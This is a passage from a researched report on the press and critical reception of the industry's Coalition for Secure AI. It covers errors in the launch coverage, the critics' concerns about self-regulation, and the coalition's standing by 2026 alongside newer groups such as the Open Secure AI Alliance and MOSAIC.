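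Some CoSAI founders have since joined another industry group. On 27 July 2026 NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with nearly forty members, to build and share open models and tools for cyber defence. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists Cisco and IBM among the founding partners, and w.media's *Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) also lists Microsoft. Muncaster's *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026) reported that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent at the launch, for reasons that were "not clear". The published lists are partial, so it is uncertain whether the other seven CoSAI founders joined. By September the alliance had become a Linux Foundation project and was inviting new members, according to Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. Companies did not have to leave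 CoSAI to join the alliance, since employees of Cisco and IBM were still co-chairing CoSAI's two governing bodies in the month of the launch.

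## How the press and outside commentators received it

Most of the launch coverage repeated what the founders had written about themselves. IT-Online, a South African trade site, reprinted OASIS Open's press release almost word for word. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, condensed it. Carter's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and More Launch Coalition for Secure AI* combined text from the release with quotes from sponsors. McKay's *Tech Industry Launches Coalition for Secure AI* reworded the founders' statements inside quotation marks. For example, David LaBianca of Google spoke in the release of "the necessity of democratizing" knowledge about securing AI, but McKay quoted him as saying "We need to democratize" it.

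Counting the articles also overstates the amount of separate reporting. Campus Technology's *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group* (2024) is the same article as THE Journal's *Industry Group Tackles AI Safety and Security*, and OODA Loop's *CoSAI* is a short summary of a SecurityWeek report.

### What the news reports added and got wrong

Axios did the most original reporting. It quoted Adkins's remarks in Aspen, which were not in the release, and pointed out that many members already had their own standards for securing AI or were working on them. This was probably the most useful observation in the launch coverage. Under CoSAI's charter, a company with its own framework, such as Google with SAIF, would have to decide for itself whether to replace it, adapt it or leave it alone.

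Axios wrote that "the promise of the group" was that each company would follow the same rigorous security standards, but neither the charter nor any sponsor's launch statement contained such a promise. The claim may have come from the charter's aim of "standardization", which commits CoSAI to promoting common frameworks without requiring Microsoft or OpenAI to use them.

Axios was wrong that the industry was coming together on these issues for the first time. Five of CoSAI's founders had joined the Cloud Security Alliance's initiative in 2023. Axios also described the workstream for defenders as helping them find the best uses for AI in their work, while the framework planned in the charter was about what to spend on countering attackers' use of AI.

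Roth's short report for The Verge, *The biggest names in AI have teamed up to promote AI security*, stayed close to the release but added that nobody yet knew how much CoSAI would affect the industry. Roth gave two examples of concerns about generative AI: leaks of confidential information and automated discrimination. The charter covers leaks but excludes bias, so CoSAI would not address a model that gives worse answers to people who write in a dialect unless an attacker had tampered with the model to cause this. A reader could easily have assumed that CoSAI would work on discrimination, though Roth did not write that.

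SiliconANGLE relied on the release and Google's blog post, but explained the supply-chain problem better than either. A team has to identify an application's outside components before it can check them for flaws, and identifying them takes a long time in a large project. Many teams also use other people's models because training their own would cost too much, and those models can contain vulnerabilities. SiliconANGLE's one clear mistake was to list GenLab, a venture studio, as a rival of OpenAI and Anthropic.

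Gladys Rama of THE Journal read both the charter and the release. The article lists the topics CoSAI excluded and mentions the paper due by the end of the year. Rama also wrote that CoSAI believed its membership made it "uniquely positioned" to set widely adopted standards, a stronger claim than either the release or the charter makes.

Silicon Republic noted that no government had required the initiative, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul that May. It also reported that the start-up investor Y Combinator had recently signed an open letter against a California bill that would make AI developers more responsible for safety. Y Combinator was not a CoSAI founder, but its letter helps explain why some readers would suspect that a voluntary industry scheme was a way to avoid regulation.

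### "Safety" in the headlines

Several outlets described CoSAI as a coalition for AI safety. In *CoSAI's dream team*, Eliaçık (2024) described the companies as joining forces "for AI safety" in the headline and as tackling "AI security challenges" in the opening paragraph. Silicon Republic wrote of "safety standards". DailyAI's *Big Tech AI names join the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI)* (2024) quoted the charter's list of excluded topics in full, yet predicted that CoSAI would be a valuable source of "AI safety best practices". It also expressed hope that Ilya Sutskever and others who had left OpenAI over safety concerns would contribute.

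The founders were partly responsible for this. OASIS Open left the exclusions out of its press release, so a reporter had to read the charter to find them. Six of the fourteen sponsors also used the word "safe" or "safety" in their launch statements: Anthropic, Chainguard, GenLab, Microsoft, OpenAI and PayPal. Shaun Khalfan of PayPal, for example, promised standards for "safe, secure AI for everyone".

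The mistake matters because "safety" suggests a much broader effort. Someone who read only the headlines would have expected the companies to work together on misinformation, hallucinations and hateful output, which the charter leaves to others.

### Criticisms and replies

The main named critic was Peter Wood, chief technology officer of the recruitment firm Spectrum Search. In ITPro's *Transparency is "vital" in big tech's new coalition on AI safety*, he worried that large companies would write guidelines to suit themselves, and that self-regulation would become "a wall against newer contenders". The best reply is that start-ups can legally ignore CoSAI's guidance, which is free to use and, as Adkins said in Aspen, not a regulation.

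That reply is good for now, but guidance can become an obligation indirectly. A bank or a government agency could require its suppliers to follow CoSAI's advice, and a firm with five engineers would find this harder than Google would, even if the documents cost nothing. The CFO's *Is the new Coalition for Secure AI just a publicity stunt?* also suggested that CoSAI's standards could influence future regulation. Either development would make Wood's objection much stronger, but CoSAI's supply-chain papers from 2025 were not meant to become formal standards.

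The CFO also asked whether smaller companies would have a meaningful say. Anyone may contribute to the technical work, and some small firms report having larger roles. In statements that OASIS Open published for the first anniversary, Alex Polyakov of the start-up Adversa AI described the firm as a co-lead of the workstream on AI agents, and Priyanka Tembey of Operant AI reported joining CoSAI's board. But both firms sell AI security, as did many of the start-ups that OASIS Open welcomed in September 2024. Wood was worried about small companies that build AI and would have to accept the guidance. Those companies have less reason to spend time on CoSAI than companies that sell security.

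Wood also called transparency "vital", and warned that without it the rules might be "more about managing the story around AI" than about security. CoSAI is fairly open about its own workings. It publishes its governance documents and the names of its sponsors, board members and steering committee members on GitHub, and contributors hold their technical discussions in public. But outsiders can't see how far the members follow the guidance they write.

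Wood's "principal worry", who would be held accountable, remains. Saying "It's not a regulation" doesn't address it, because the lack of any obligation is the problem. Other arrangements are possible without a new law. RAND, an American research organisation, describes several models for AI security, including an industry consortium that certifies firms that comply. CoSAI's charter does not provide for certification.

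Cohere's safety framework cites the company's founding membership of CoSAI as an example of its work with outside organisations. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Cohere 25 per cent for sharing information with industry peers and governments, because the framework named several outside bodies but did not specifically mention authorities.

The CFO asked in its headline whether CoSAI was a publicity stunt. The best evidence that it was not is that CoSAI later published guidance, which a stunt would not have needed. Publicity was still part of what Premier Sponsors paid for. The CFO also suggested that critics might blame the fragmentation of AI security on "the very companies now claiming to solve it". Axios's point about members' existing standards gives this some support, although others were also issuing guidance.

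Doug Winter, chief executive of the sales software company Seismic, collected similar complaints in a TechRadar opinion piece, *What the Coalition for Secure AI means for the AI industry*. He also reported a new one, writing that "many have questioned" the absence of well-known security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet. The complaint was overstated even at the launch, because Chainguard, Cisco and Wiz all sold security products. It has weakened since, because more security companies have joined, including Palo Alto Networks. OASIS Open did not name Fortinet as a sponsor in its September 2024 or July 2025 announcements.

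Winter nevertheless supported CoSAI as a "placeholder" until governments were ready to take over, arguing that companies needed a common framework immediately and that only the developers understood the technology well enough to write one. Wood argued more mildly that standards might take longer if governments worked alone. This is a reasonable case for starting with voluntary guidance, though CoSAI took eleven months to publish its first paper.

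Winter's comparison with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, is less convincing because the GDPR was binding and carried large fines. Winter argued that companies "rallied around" the GDPR and that CoSAI could start the same process. But the GDPR's lesson for AI security, if any, is that companies converge on a framework when they have to. Winter repeatedly called CoSAI's guidance "regulations", which hides this difference.

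### Who did not comment

This is a small amount of criticism. ITPro's headline cites "experts", but the article quotes only Wood. Neither Winter nor the CFO names any of the critics. Neither Wood nor Winter works mainly in AI security, and most of their objections would apply to any group of large companies writing its own rules. The objections are still worth answering, but they are not a technical review of CoSAI's plans.

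There is no known reaction to the launch from an independent security researcher or a government official. Even MeriTalk, which has a government readership, quoted only LaBianca and Santos. The main news reports quoted no civil-society groups. At Black Hat that August, Jason Clinton, himself a representative of a founding member, told Infosecurity Magazine that CoSAI wanted more input from the public sector.

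Security practitioners came closest to giving a verdict on CoSAI two years later, when Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026) quoted several of them on a different group, NVIDIA's new alliance. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, said that many of the new AI security initiatives were trying to set industry standards "before governments step in". Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, wanted the leading model developers to take part and the industry to agree on liability when an AI agent exceeds its authority. CoSAI does include those developers, but its shared responsibility framework assigns tasks within an AI system, which is different from assigning liability when something goes wrong.

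### CoSAI's place in 2026

By 2026, the security company Zenity counted CoSAI among the "older, more established efforts" in which the same few companies keep reappearing. Zenity found this unsurprising because those companies also run the advanced models that most such groups exist to protect.

Fortune's April 2026 article *AI security leaders gather in Washington as risks mount* (Goldman, 2026) covered a meeting of security specialists and standards bodies. Goldman listed CoSAI with six others, including NIST and the Cloud Security Alliance, as organisations that "help set the rules organizations around the world follow". This is considerable status for a group less than two years old, but it rests on a single mention. Goldman quoted nobody from CoSAI and discussed none of its papers.

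Goldman was less flattering about the field, saying that the rules were "struggling to keep up" and that companies faced overlapping frameworks and competing recommendations. CoSAI's founders had made much the same complaint in 2024. Specialists had not agreed on how to measure whether an AI system is secure. Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning pointed out that existing benchmarks mostly test how well AI performs security tasks, not how secure the AI itself is. CoSAI's planned scorecard would have needed a way to measure the security of AI systems.

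Other evidence supports Goldman's description. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 7,000 recommended practices on AI safety as well as security from 52 reports. Rob T. Lee, research chief at the SANS Institute, said in its *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) that defenders had been complaining about conflicting guidance "for two years", roughly as long as CoSAI had existed. CoSAI had not solved the problem, though it did not cause it and may have kept it from getting worse.

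The bodies at the April meeting responded by forming another group, MOSAIC, to coordinate the guidance they already publish. CoSAI was a founding member. Lee said this was the first time the organisations writing the frameworks had worked on the problem together, apart from some one-on-one collaborations. CoSAI had promised in its 2024 charter to work with other groups to avoid duplication, but by Lee's account that cooperation had been limited. MOSAIC's working groups would begin with terminology, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026). Its members planned to define terms including "safety" and "security".
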